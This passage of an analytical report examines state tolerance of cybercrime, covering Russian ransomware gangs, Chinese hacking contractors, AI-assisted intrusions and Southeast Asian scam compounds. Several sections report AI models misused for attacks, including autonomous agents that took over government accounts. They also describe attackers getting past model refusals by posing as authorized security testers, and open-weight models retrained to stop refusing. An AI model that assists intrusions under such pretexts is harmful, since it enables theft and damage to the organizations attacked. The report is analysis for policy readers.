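DFRLab argues that letting the officer be punished protected the FSB's racket rather than starting a crackdown. If he could take criminals' money, fail them and keep his freedom, other criminals would stop paying the FSB. This is plausible but hard to test, and the case doesn't fit the bargain very well, because the six hackers had stolen from Americans, which should have kept them safe. DFRLab concedes that nobody outside knows why the ministry arrested them. It suggests that the Americans may have requested the arrests, or that Russians were using the shops to hide purchases from financial regulators.

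Other cases suggest that connections matter at least as much as rules. Maksim Yakubets, who heads the gang Evil Corp, is the son-in-law of an influential former FSB official, who shielded him from prosecution. In 2022 Russia imprisoned 21 members of the group Lurk. One of them had published material claiming that the FSB recruited them to break into the US Democratic Party's systems, but the authorities never mentioned the FSB officers supposedly involved. The "social contract" may therefore be less a policy than a large number of private deals. If so, a change in the Kremlin's position would not end them immediately.

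### Attacks before elections

If gangs do favors for the state, they might time their attacks around political events such as elections. Stanford researchers Karen Nershi and Shelby Grossman tested this in *Assessing the Political Motivations Behind Ransomware Attacks*, which they presented in 2022. They collected records of more than 4,000 victims in 102 countries, attacked between May 2019 and May 2022, from the websites where gangs name victims to shame them into paying. They sorted the gangs into those probably based in Russia and those based elsewhere, and compared the number of attacks on days shortly before a national election with the number on other days. The analysis focused on six democracies with the most victims.

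Attacks by Russia-based gangs increased in the months before elections. Two months before the vote, an organization in one of the six countries was about 40 percent more likely than usual to suffer such an attack on a given day. Attacks by gangs based elsewhere did not increase similarly. If election campaigns simply made organizations careless or quicker to pay, attacks by all gangs should have increased.

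The study can't show that anyone in Moscow asked for the attacks. The result supports the idea of occasional favors, but it is equally consistent with gangs guessing what their hosts would like. Gangs might also attack before an election because their members dislike the target country. The study's six countries held only a handful of national elections in three years, and one of these was the American election of 2020, when millions of people were working from home because of the pandemic. The gangs' websites leave out many victims who paid quickly. Researchers often have to guess a gang's location from its language and habits, and affiliates of one gang may live in several countries.

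### The Geneva summit and the REvil arrests

The United States has put concentrated pressure on Russia over these gangs once, in 2021. In May, the gang DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, and the company shut down a pipeline that carried much of the American East Coast's fuel. Soon afterwards, REvil attacked the meat producer JBS. When President Biden met President Putin in Geneva on June 16, he gave Putin a list of 16 sectors, including energy and water, that he considered off limits to attack, and demanded that Russia act against criminals on its territory.

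Putin denied that Russia was the problem, telling reporters in Geneva that, according to American sources, most of the world's cyberattacks came from the United States, followed by Canada, two Latin American countries and Britain. He said Russia had answered all the American inquiries it received, ten in 2020 and two so far in 2021, while Washington had ignored 45 Russian inquiries in 2020 and 35 in the first half of 2021. The inquiries are not public, so outsiders can't check whether Russia's answers were useful, but his figures are some evidence against the common assumption that only one side ignores requests. Russia has also promoted a UN cybercrime convention as the proper channel for such cases.

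For half a year, Biden's demand that Russia act against ransomware gangs seemed to have failed. In July REvil attacked the software company Kaseya and through it as many as 1,500 businesses. Biden told Putin by phone that he expected Russia to act even when the state had not ordered an attack. REvil's websites went offline a few days later, and nobody has publicly established why. In September the FBI's deputy director, Paul Abbate, said he saw no indication of a Russian crackdown. REvil reappeared, but in October several countries broke into its servers in a joint operation and forced it offline again. Recorded Future's *Ransomware Enforcement Operations in 2020 and 2021* notes that American extradition requests still produced nothing.

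On January 14, 2022, the FSB announced that it had raided 25 addresses linked to 14 suspected members of REvil and seized 426 million rubles, $600,000 in cash and 20 luxury cars. It said it had acted at the request of the United States. An American official said one of the people arrested was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack.

The raids, which found 14 people at 25 addresses, showed that the Russian government can act against ransomware gangs, but they are much weaker evidence that pressure on it works. More than 100,000 Russian troops were then massed near Ukraine, and Moscow may have wanted to offer Washington something or remind it of what Russia could withhold. Russia also lost little by giving up REvil, because foreign police had already wrecked the gang's business. DFRLab considers the Western coverage of the arrests "wildly overhyped".

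Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and the cooperation ended. In April a Russian Security Council official said that the United States had closed the channel for talks on cybersecurity. Russian investigators could no longer expect evidence from American victims, and the case that reached court dealt mainly with stolen payment card data. In October 2024 a court in St. Petersburg sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years. Four others pleaded guilty and received five years in June 2025, but the court released them because they had already spent so long in custody.

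This sequence is discouraging for those who design pressure, because a host state that arrests criminals to improve relations with a target state can stop as soon as it no longer values the relationship. In the decision rule given earlier, the penalty S only has an effect if the host would not have faced it anyway. After February 2022 Russia was already under heavy sanctions for the war, so there was little left to threaten it with over ransomware. American lawmakers have proposed a separate "state sponsor of ransomware" label, which faces the same difficulty.

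### How much the gangs use AI

On October 14, 2026, CBS News reported in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) that 84 percent of surveyed victims had experienced attacks in which criminals exploited AI. That figure is a share of victims, many of whom had suffered several attacks, and not a share of attacks as the headline suggests.

The number comes from Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), which draws on the same survey as the figures on threats to families. Semperis sells protection for identity systems, the software that controls who can log in to a network. In its own summary, Semperis states that 84 percent of attacks "weaponized AI in some way", so the mistake of writing "attacks" for "victims" did not start with the headline. The summary doesn't define "weaponized", but it includes two other figures. 40 percent of respondents said they had suffered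 an "AI-based" attack, and 44 percent said that attackers had exploited the victim's own AI agents or systems.

Those two figures add up to exactly 84, which may be a coincidence. But if Semperis reached its total by adding them, the AI belonged to the victim in more than half of the "linked" cases. Even the 40 percent is based on the impressions of people who saw the results of an attack but seldom the attacker's tools. Someone who receives a fluent fraudulent email can't tell whether a chatbot or a person with good English wrote it.

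Security researchers also scorned an earlier claim that AI powered 80 percent of ransomware. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) made the claim in a working paper from the MIT Sloan business school and the company Safe Security. They studied 2,800 ransomware attacks and wrote that AI was "now automating entire attack sequences". Socket's *Security Community Slams MIT-Linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* describes the criticism. One critic, Kevin Beaumont, wrote that he had "never seen an 'AI ransomware' incident ever". Socket added that such numbers often come from surveys or marketing rather than incident data.

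Beaumont's remark is now out of date. Axios' *AI ransomware attacks are coming* (2025) reported in October 2025 that security responders still regarded most criminal uses of AI as outliers, although researchers had seen gangs use chatbots to write code, polish fraudulent messages and negotiate ransoms. According to TechCentral.ie's *Autonomous attacks ushered cybercrime into AI era in 2025* (2026), the security company Malwarebytes found that people still ran most intrusions manually in 2025, but it also recorded the first confirmed attacks orchestrated by AI. By August 2026, investigators knew of a case, called Jadepuffer, in which an AI agent did much of the work of a ransomware attack. People still chose the victim, started the agent and supplied the infrastructure, according to Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026).

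Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*, which the security company Bitdefender published in November 2026, gives the most detailed account of an attack apparently carried out by a person and a language model together. Someone working with the ransomware gang 3AM had broken into a school in Britain and reached other schools from there. On September 13 the attacker ran a command that failed and repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later. A version with one small change followed after 49 seconds, and a complete rewrite for a different tool after another 47. Across nine retries the delay stayed between 40 and 101 seconds however large the change was, but moving on to a new task took minutes. A person would need longer for a rewrite than for a small correction, and Baciu infers that a person chose each task and a language model handled the retries. The attacker also tried to reach the school's backup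 software with a login method that did not match the manual, a typical mistake for a model writing from memory.

Bitdefender could not examine the attacker's computer, so it does not know which model was involved, whether the model ran locally, or even whether a person was copying text back and forth. The company had also never investigated an attack of this kind before. A survey covering hundreds of intrusions is unlikely to establish these details when careful forensic work on a single intrusion could not.

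Baciu separates attacks in which AI writes the malware, attacks in which it helps human programmers, and attacks in which it operates the intrusion. The surveys mostly combine these categories and probably capture help with deception more than anything else. In a survey of 953 professionals by the security company Proofpoint (2026), 65 percent of the affected organizations said AI had made the attack more effective. Yet Proofpoint's strategy chief, Ryan Kalember, told Greenberg (2026) that AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" and had mainly improved the attacks that lead to it, such as fraudulent emails and stolen passwords. The evidence so far suggests that attackers routinely use AI to prepare attacks and that AI partly runs a small but growing number of intrusions. Microsoft's latest threat report, covered by Geller (2026) in October, also describes AI automating ransomware attacks.

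Almost none of this evidence distinguishes gangs in Russia from gangs elsewhere. Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ransomware Report Finds AI Accelerating, Not Replacing Human-Led Attacks* reports that the company Securin analyzed thousands of victims and found that AI lets more people take part in ransomware. If newcomers can work alone, corrupt officials will have more small operations to take money from.

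### Working around Russia

Governments that can't get a gang arrested can still attack its servers, suppliers and money. The most systematic record of these efforts is the Ransomware Countermeasures Tracker, which lists arrests, sanctions, takedowns and recovered ransoms. It is run by Virtual Routes, a European research organization, whose *The long road to holding ransomware criminals accountable* (2026) announced 24 new entries, 20 of them covering July to September 2026. According to Cybil Portal's *Ransomware Countermeasures Tracker* (2025), the tracker is meant to provide a baseline for later studies of whether governments are effective. A rising count therefore shows that governments are acting more often, but not whether the gangs are weaker.

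Operation Endgame, the largest international police action against cybercrime up to 2025, shows how objectives have shifted from arresting suspects toward disrupting their infrastructure. Its second phase produced warrants for 20 people, mostly in Russia, whom the police did not expect to catch. SWP notes that in May 2025 the United States published charges against an overlapping group of 17 suspects, which it had kept secret since 2022. Prosecutors usually keep such charges secret so that a suspect will travel and can be arrested, as Seleznev was. Publishing them gives up most of the chance of such an arrest. The police instead reported seizing 300 servers and shutting down 650 internet domains.

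The takedown of LockBit in February 2024 is a better test of what this achieves. LockBit rented its software to affiliates, who broke into companies and shared the ransom. According to the British National Crime Agency, which led the operation, LockBit then carried out fewer attacks and padded its list of victims with duplicates and made-up entries. But Arete, a company that responds to cyberattacks, reported that some of the affiliates moved to other gangs. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 800 incidents that the security firm S-RM handled in 2025 and describes a wider ransomware business that was expanding and fragmenting. In 2021 Fortune said operations against criminal networks were generally little more than whac-a-mole while the masterminds were out of reach, and the comparison still holds for gangs whose leaders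 stay in Russia.

Suppliers may be a better target, because many gangs share them. In May 2026 European police, with FBI support, took down First VPN Service, which hid its customers' locations. On July 13 the United States, in coordination with Britain, sanctioned the service and its administrator, Dmytro Rashevskyi, along with Yegeniy Silayev, who sold tools that disguise malware as safe software. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans* names ransomware groups as the service's customers. SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026) explains that the sanctions freeze the listed parties' assets within American jurisdiction and forbid transactions with them. Someone with no American bank account loses little directly, but foreign companies may refuse to deal with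 him.

On the same day, Britain sanctioned 24 people and entities in its first joint cyber package with the EU, including criminal networks that it ties to Russian intelligence (Willkie's *UK and EU impose joint sanctions targeting Russian cyber networks* (2026)). It's too early to know whether the July measures have worked, but an earlier case suggests how suppliers respond. After the United States sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian company that rented servers to criminals, officials found a front company, Hypercore, and sanctioned it too, according to Cybersecurity Help's *The US and partners sanction Russian bulletproof hosting firms linked to ransomware*.

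Police have also gone after the money. Palmer (2026) reported in *Ransomware Crypto Laundering Platform Taken Out by FBI and Europol* that in June 2026 the FBI, Europol and others seized the domain of AudiA6, a service that laundered ransom payments, and arrested suspects. Victims seem to be paying less often. The share who paid fell from 78 percent in Semperis's 2024 report to 69 percent and then 59 percent in the next two. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders, found that the median demand and payment had both dropped, although the average recovery cost had risen. It is unclear from either survey how much of this is due to the police, since better backups would have the same effect. Fewer payments should also leave the gangs less money for bribes.

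Disruption hurts the gang but has almost no effect on the host state. Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations told New Lines Magazine that prosecutions do not change Moscow's calculation, because the hackers still bring in revenue and disrupt Western economies. Smeets (2025), in *The Ransomware Playbook and How to Disrupt It*, used the tracker to follow government action through 11 stages of a ransomware operation and called for stronger national strategies. The Counter Ransomware Initiative, through which governments coordinate against ransomware, met so quietly in Singapore in October 2026 that Pérez-Alonso (2026), in *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?*, questioned whether it still had momentum.

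Police can arrest gang members much more easily where the host state helps. On September 30, 2026, police raided eight houses in Greece, Romania, Britain and Spain and seized five servers belonging to KillSec, a gang responsible for around 1,000 attempted attacks. Reddick (2026), in *Police disrupt KillSec ransomware, arrest suspected teenage leader*, reports that its suspected leader was a 16-year-old Romanian living in Spain. In November Ukraine arrested four suspected key members of a network that had extorted $40.5 million from at least 28 companies. The network included Russians and former members of Conti, a gang closely tied to Trickbot. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine exposes ransomware network extorting US oil, healthcare firms*, reports that Ukrainian police, working with the FBI, searched 66 places in Kyiv and 11 other regions. They could not search the homes of any members living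 in Russia.

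## Hacking contractors and open AI models in China

Many of the Chinese hackers whom Western governments accuse work for registered companies that compete for government contracts. Russia's ransomware gangs, by contrast, get their money from victims and occasionally help the state. The FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks*, a public notice from March 2025, describes two of the Chinese companies' customers: the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence service, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. According to the FBI, both ask firms that advertise ordinary security services to break into networks as well.

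A state can order a contractor's break-in, buy the stolen data afterwards, or merely allow the work. Only the last is passive tolerance, and a single company can do all three kinds of work in the same month.

### i-Soon

In February 2024 someone posted internal documents and chats from i-Soon, a Shanghai hacking contractor, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The leak contained more than 570 files, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Foreign Intelligence Hackers and Their Place in the PRC Intelligence Community*. Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace* (2024) reports that experts who reviewed the files thought they were genuine. The company operated openly, and in 2021 the government of Sichuan province named it one of the top 30 information security companies.

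One leaked document lists organizations that i-Soon had hacked and the fee for each. i-Soon earned $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry and less for data from other ministries. Employees complained about their pay and hoped for jobs elsewhere. SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon* describes a chat about an employee who had hacked a university that was not on the target list, which a supervisor dismissed as an accident. SentinelOne thinks the leaker chose the files to embarrass the company, so the files may show i-Soon at its worst.

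In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees, two officers of the Ministry of Public Security and two hackers from a group called APT27. The Justice Department alleges that i-Soon carried out some intrusions at the request of the two ministries, including some against critics of the Chinese government abroad. In other cases it broke in on its own initiative, then sold or tried to sell the data to at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries. It charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox. All the defendants were at large when the charges became public, so no court had tested these allegations.

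Prosecutors also say that when the government did not want some data, the hackers sold it to other customers. The APT27 hackers, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, sold to buyers both with and without ties to the Chinese government. Zhou used i-Soon to sell some of the data that Yin stole. Prosecutors say Yin also took part in the break-in at the US Treasury in late 2024.

Buying stolen data afterwards is harder to classify than ordering a theft. A police bureau that pays for a foreign ministry's email knows that somebody broke the law to get it. The payment also directly helps the hackers, so the bureau is more than a passive sponsor by Byman's definition, even though it never chose the victim. Because contractors can't be sure what will sell, they break into far more systems than any government asked them to. The Justice Department blames this speculative hacking for leaving many computers open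 to attacks by third parties. Sales to private customers are closer to mere tolerance, if the authorities know about them.

Dakota Cary, a China specialist at SentinelOne, told Krebs on Security that the government's requirements "drive a competitive marketplace of independent contractor hackers-for-hire". In such a market, no senior official needs to approve a particular theft. Tucker and Kang (2025), in *12 Chinese hackers and officials charged by U.S. prosecutors*, describe the arrangement as a way to give state security cover and deniability. This worked poorly in the case of i-Soon, whose price list became public, but it may still work for the central government, which can call any one deal the business of a provincial bureau. The decision rule assumes a single actor, which is especially doubtful here because dozens of bureaus benefit while the foreign ministry deals with the complaints.

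### Nanjing Xinjiuwei

The Jamestown Foundation thought the i-Soon leak might lead Beijing to investigate its contractors and reform the trade. Any reform that followed did not stop one of i-Soon's former customers from dealing with another contractor. Unit 9086, a state security unit in Guangxi, had two contracts with i-Soon in 2019. In June 2026 it had a business relationship with Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, according to *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory by the FBI, NSA and CNMF.

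Nanjing Xinjiuwei was founded in 2018 and employs a group of hackers who call themselves QTFY. The group built two platforms, QScan and QTRouter. QScan searched the internet for weak points and broke into devices such as home routers and security cameras. QTRouter relayed traffic through those devices, so an attack directed from China appeared to come from somewhere near the victim. On one day in 2024, QScan processed more than two million tasks.

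On August 26, 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized the internet domains behind both platforms. It listed NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate among the group's victims, but two days later it changed "victims" to "targets". The department said the edits made the release match the government's sworn affidavit (Stanciuc, 2026). According to the advisory's timeline, the group's attempts on the Senate in March 2026 and on election systems in 2019 and 2026 failed. NASA had already installed the patch that stopped the 2019 attacks on it.

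The confirmed intrusions were serious. In May 2024 the group stole data from more than 300 organizations in the United States and elsewhere, including defense contractors and universities. That September it used previously unknown software flaws to get into three Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. But a government that overstates its case and has to correct it within two days gives the accused state an easy reply and makes the next accusation less persuasive.

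The evidence that the state bought the group's work is good. The Bureau, a Canadian news site that summarized the affidavit, reports that the Ministry of State Security paid the company. Some of the hackers were former soldiers who used their military contacts to win contracts. The advisory adds that government personnel in four parts of China appear to have used QTRouter themselves, which would mean the state did more than buy stolen data.

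The evidence that the state gave orders is weaker. Payments and contracts do not show who chose a particular target, such as the American children's hospital that the group scanned in June 2021. The state may also have allowed some of the group's business without ordering it. Members bought and sold software exploits and access to victims' networks among freelancers. According to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*, the FBI found that the group also had customers outside the Chinese government, but the FBI did not identify them.

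Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency (NSA), thinks the outrage about the state contracts is misplaced. He told Security Magazine that if the company's name were replaced with that of Lockheed Martin, the American defense contractor, the story would be about a US company enabling hacking for the US. He has a point, since the United States also hires private companies for offensive cyber work. If Nanjing Xinjiuwei was doing what its government customers wanted, the state was delegating the hacking, not just tolerating it. The comparison is weaker for the freelance trade, because QTFY's members sold access to other people's networks on the side, and no controls like those Mannan lists for American contractors seem to have stopped them.

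The seizure disabled both platforms because their code contained the addresses of the seized domains. Prosecutors used a money laundering law that covers international payments made to promote a crime to seize the domains. In one of those payments, a QTFY account sent $85.70 through PayPal to register a domain with a company in Phoenix.

Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, doubts that disrupting these botnets will change Beijing's mind. The United States had disrupted three networks of hijacked devices serving Chinese espionage since December 2023, and two came from private companies. After the first disruption, a sister network more than doubled in size. The contractor pays some money to replace a disrupted network, but the Chinese state pays very little.

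### Three cases involving AI

QScan automated its work without AI agents. Since 2025, investigators have described several operations in which AI models did work that skilled people used to do. Three of these are the main evidence about AI and hacking linked to China, and the attribution is much firmer for some than for others.

The first is the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. That September, hackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic called it the first documented large cyberattack to run without substantial human intervention, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated Bloomberg report from August 2026. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target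 in Taiwan* points out that people still did a significant amount of the work.

Anthropic attributed the campaign to hackers backed by the Chinese state. It was in a good position to know what the hackers had done, since they used its service. But records of requests seldom include the name of an attacker's employer, so outsiders largely have to trust Anthropic's judgement about who the hackers worked for. Anthropic also has a stake in the matter, since it competes with Chinese developers and blocks Chinese-controlled companies from its services.

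The Taiwan case has the best-documented results and the weakest link to a state. In early July 2026, an intruder used up to eight AI agents against Taiwanese government systems over four days. The agents took over at least 85 accounts and extracted more than 2,500 personnel records. They then scanned a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses. These figures come from Dream, an Israeli security company that found nearly 1,400 of the attacker's working files online.

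Dream concluded that the operator worked in Chinese, but Dream did not connect the attack to any state or known group (Lagonsin, 2026, *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*). Much of the coverage went further. The summary at the top of TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* states that China launched the attack, although Dream had not shown that any government directed it. An operator who works in Chinese may be a state employee, a contractor, a criminal or someone living outside China.

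Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that AI agents had helped to attack government agencies in July and said the attack had the characteristics of an "overseas source". Taiwan has good reason to blame Beijing, but AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026) notes that the ministry's statement didn't mention China. The ministry described a mixture of manual work and AI agents, a more modest claim than Dream's description of the attack as "near-autonomous". It did not confirm Dream's count of accounts. Dream declined to name the government it had studied, but the Financial Times identified the agencies as Taiwanese.

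In the third case, TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, reported that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using DeepSeek and other open models for routine work. DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose models anyone can download. TeamT5 had obtained scripts and logs from several groups. One group, which it calls Grimfengxi, used DeepSeek to write code that exploits software flaws. Another, Teleboyi, used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains.

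The logs are good evidence that these groups use the models. The doubling is harder to assess because the published account doesn't include a starting number or the date from which TeamT5 counted. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on key infrastructure in 2025, only 6 percent more than the year before. The two figures may cover different periods and surely count different things, since a bureau that records millions of attacks a day must be counting mostly automated probes. A group may also attack more because its customers have ordered more. TeamT5 could not always tell which model the hackers had used, and it reported only that Huapi, another group, likely used DeepSeek to attack a Taiwanese company's email.

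None of the three cases establishes passive tolerance. Anthropic and TeamT5 both describe state-backed or state-affiliated groups, which would mean active sponsorship. In the Taiwan case, nobody has shown what Beijing knew.

### Who can see the attacker

Anthropic could stop the 2025 campaign and report it because the hackers were using its service. If they had run a downloaded open-weight model instead, its developer would have had no account to ban and no record of the attacks to report.

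Investigators then have to rely on the attacker's mistakes. Dream found its files in an online archive. CyCraft, another security firm, found a public shared drive with thousands of screenshots from a Chinese company of about ten people. The company sold hacking software for $44,500 to $74,000, and its customers included at least four hacking groups. One group's activity overlapped with that of Mustang Panda, which the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs. Careful attackers do not leave their files in public, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless attackers.

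In *Dark models*, Lee (2026) considers this change in who can see the attacker more important than the Taiwan attack itself. Kang Lee works on technology and geopolitics at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research organization. If Lee is right, open models lower the chance that others blame the host state, which is p in the decision rule.

The loss is real but easy to exaggerate, because monitored services miss a lot of misuse. The company in CyCraft's screenshots used ChatGPT to help build a tool for decrypting a stolen database of Signal messages. A group called Slime22 posed as an engineer testing security and got Claude Code to help it move through a Taiwanese technology company's systems. The attackers in Taiwan told their model much the same story, and it also complied. A company with the records still has to notice the crime in them, and a false claim of authorization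 can look exactly like a true one.

Refusals still affect which model an attacker picks. In July 2026, investigators described a Chinese-speaking hacker, known online as knaithe, who used DeepSeek to find and exploit weak systems. Poireault (2026) reports in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* that the targets were Asian organizations. According to the OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, Western AI platforms had refused the offensive tasks. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, told Bloomberg that Western models were still "highly sought-after" but took much more effort to bypass.

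The researchers had not recorded an attack using Kimi K3, a more powerful Chinese model, and believed it cost hackers too much to run. Cost will be less of a barrier as computing gets cheaper.

A developer can still see some of the use of an open-weight model. DeepSeek runs its own hosted service, and a hacker who uses it sends requests to DeepSeek, just as a Claude user sends them to Anthropic. In that case a company inside China may hold evidence of the hacking. The published accounts mostly leave open whether the hackers in these cases used the hosted service or their own copies, which matters a great deal in judging whether the state tolerated them.

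### The charge that Chinese developers report nothing

Lee accuses the companies behind Chinese models of not reporting criminal misuse of their products. If the accusation is true, they differ from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both published accounts of hackers who abused their models.

The evidence that has emerged since July 2026 is consistent with the charge that no Chinese developer has published a report on misuse of its models. Outsiders found the Taiwan intrusion and the attacks in TeamT5's logs, and DeepSeek did not respond when Bloomberg asked about TeamT5's findings. This does not prove the charge, which covers a whole industry but rests on the silence of one prominent company. No developer in any country could report much about copies of its models that run on other people's machines.

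Chinese companies may also report misuse without publishing it. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers a user breaking the law to restrict or cut off that user, keep the records and report to the authorities. On paper this is stricter than leaving disclosure to the company, but a report helps a foreign victim only if the authorities pass it on. The Ministry of Public Security, which helped issue the rules, is also one of two ministries that American prosecutors say bought stolen email from i-Soon. This gives foreign governments the same reason for suspicion as they have with the FSB's Centre 18, which both investigates and recruits hackers.

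The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt developers that do not offer one there. They therefore regulate a chatbot's answers to users in mainland China much more closely than the use of a downloaded model against a foreign target, such as a hospital in the United States.

### Beijing's answers and accusations

Beijing has for years denied that it sponsors hacking, and its foreign ministry usually answers such charges by saying that China opposes cyberattacks and fights them under its own laws. But in 2026, China's Taiwan Affairs Office did not immediately comment on the July intrusion, and neither the foreign ministry nor the embassy in Washington responded to Bloomberg about TeamT5's findings.

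China also says it is a target of foreign hacking. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people as NSA operatives and accused them of attacking the systems of the Asian Winter Games. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the center that keeps China's standard time. These accusations weaken any argument that hacking across borders is peculiar to China, but they concern operations by an American agency itself, so even if true they do not show that the United States tolerates private hackers.

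One Chinese accusation directly concerns an AI company, DeepSeek, which reported large-scale malicious attacks on its services in January 2025. Chinese state media quoted security experts who had traced the attacks to internet addresses in the United States. The BBC reported in *China's DeepSeek AI under 'large-scale malicious attacks'* that it could not verify this. Even if the tracing was correct, an address identifies only the last machine in a chain, and the attacker may be in another country. QTRouter existed to exploit this weakness, and American investigators needed account records, payments and years of work to get past it.

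### Whether releasing a model is tolerance

DeepSeek's weak safeguards were public knowledge almost from the start. Within days of the release of R1, DeepSeek's first widely noticed model, Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025) reported that one security firm had found the safeguards fairly easy to get around. Another firm found R1 four times as likely as OpenAI's o1 to write malware and other insecure code. These tests are old and cover models that DeepSeek has since replaced, but Li still described its safeguards as "very low" in August 2026. Uren (2025) warned in February of that year, in *DeepSeek Is a Win for Chinese Hackers*, that the models would give China's cyber spies a home-grown AI capability.

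The case for calling the release a form of tolerance closely follows Byman's conditions. The Chinese government could read those warnings like anyone else. It could also act, since it already makes developers control what their models produce. DeepSeek's models avoid discussing the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, so the company can evidently train a model to refuse when the state cares about the subject. A developer whose model refuses a history question but helps with malware somewhat resembles the Russian police who arrest only thieves with Russian victims. The state also benefits. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* argues that the company sacrificed safeguards to satisfy the Communist Party's desire for speed and influence.

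That last step is the weakest, because a company in a hurry has its own reasons to skimp on safety testing, and weak safeguards alone can't show that the Party wanted them. The comparison with selective policing is also flawed, because Russian police who ignore a thief know whom they are ignoring, while a developer that releases a model doesn't know who will download it or why. Passive tolerance, as Byman and Maurer describe it, concerns people whom a government leaves alone. Extending the term to a general-purpose product would make every country that permits open-weight releases a host state, including the United States, where Meta and OpenAI have published such models.

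Better safeguards might not have prevented much either. Anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing, and falsely claiming to be running an authorized security test worked on the closely guarded Claude as well as on the model used in Taiwan. Defenders can also download the same weights as attackers. Nobody can recall a model after people around the world have copied it, so a government can do little to stop this kind of help once the model is released.

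The objections are stronger than the charge, at least for the release alone. A state can reasonably be faulted for letting a company publish a model without testing whether it will help someone hack a hospital, but that is negligence about a product, which is separate from tolerating the people who misuse it. Chinese police can still arrest those people and, where they use a Chinese company's hosted service, demand their records. Knaithe is known by an online name, and TeamT5 has logs from several groups. If a target state gave Beijing evidence of this kind about a hacker with no state employer and the hacker kept working undisturbed, that state would have a much better case that China tolerates misuse than it has from DeepSeek's release of a model.

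## Scam compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar

A scam compound is a guarded site where workers defraud strangers over the internet. A compound may hold thousands of people behind razor wire, so local authorities can hardly claim to be unaware of it, whereas they might miss a hacker working from an apartment.

A July 2026 study by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), covered by McPherson for Reuters, estimated that victims in East Asia, Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand lost between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion to scams in 2025. That range excludes Americans, who the US government estimates lost $10 billion to Southeast Asian scam centers in 2024. According to RTHK's *Online scam losses at least tripled to US$114b in 2025* (2026), losses had at least tripled since 2023. UNODC's earlier estimate of $18 billion to $37 billion for 2023 (UNODC, 2024) covered only East and Southeast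 Asia, so some of the increase may come from counting more countries.

### How a compound makes money

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the business, based on interviews with 145 insiders. Of the interviewees, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the rest included managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found many of the interviewees through charities that help survivors, so the sample can't be used to estimate what share of all workers came against their will.

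A compound often works like a business park. The owner supplies offices, dormitories, food and guards, and several fraud companies rent space. Managers arrange protection from the local authorities, and owners can sell protection too. The US Treasury says that Zhao Hui, a Cambodian national, leased a compound from the Prince Group, a conglomerate, and paid protection fees to its chairman, Chen Zhi (Newsroom America's *Treasury Sanctions Cambodian Scam Center Operator and Burma Militia Commanders* (2026)). Zhao also had his own compound and managed its leases.

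Recruiters lure people to the compounds with false job offers. UNODC has identified people from at least 80 countries and territories in the region's compounds. Amnesty International's *Falling Through the Cracks* (2026) draws on interviews with 73 people who had been held captive in compounds in Cambodia. One, a 20-year-old Ugandan, had expected to teach English, but her managers made her work as a model for romance scams. All 73 had suffered or witnessed torture or other ill-treatment, usually after someone tried to escape. Debt also keeps workers from leaving, because companies overcharge them for everything they use, and one insider interviewed by Gressel and colleagues was even billed for "breathing seaside air".

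In a typical fraud, a worker first contacts strangers through dating profiles or a text apparently sent to the wrong number, and finds out who has money and who is lonely. The worker then poses as a friend or lover for weeks or months and gradually brings up a talent for investing. One survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, because most men wouldn't ask much about it. Finally, a senior operator takes over and steers the victim to a fake investment site, which a gang can buy for a little over $200. The site shows large gains and often lets the victim withdraw a small sum, which makes it look genuine. When the victim later tries to take out more, the scammers demand invented fees or freeze the account.

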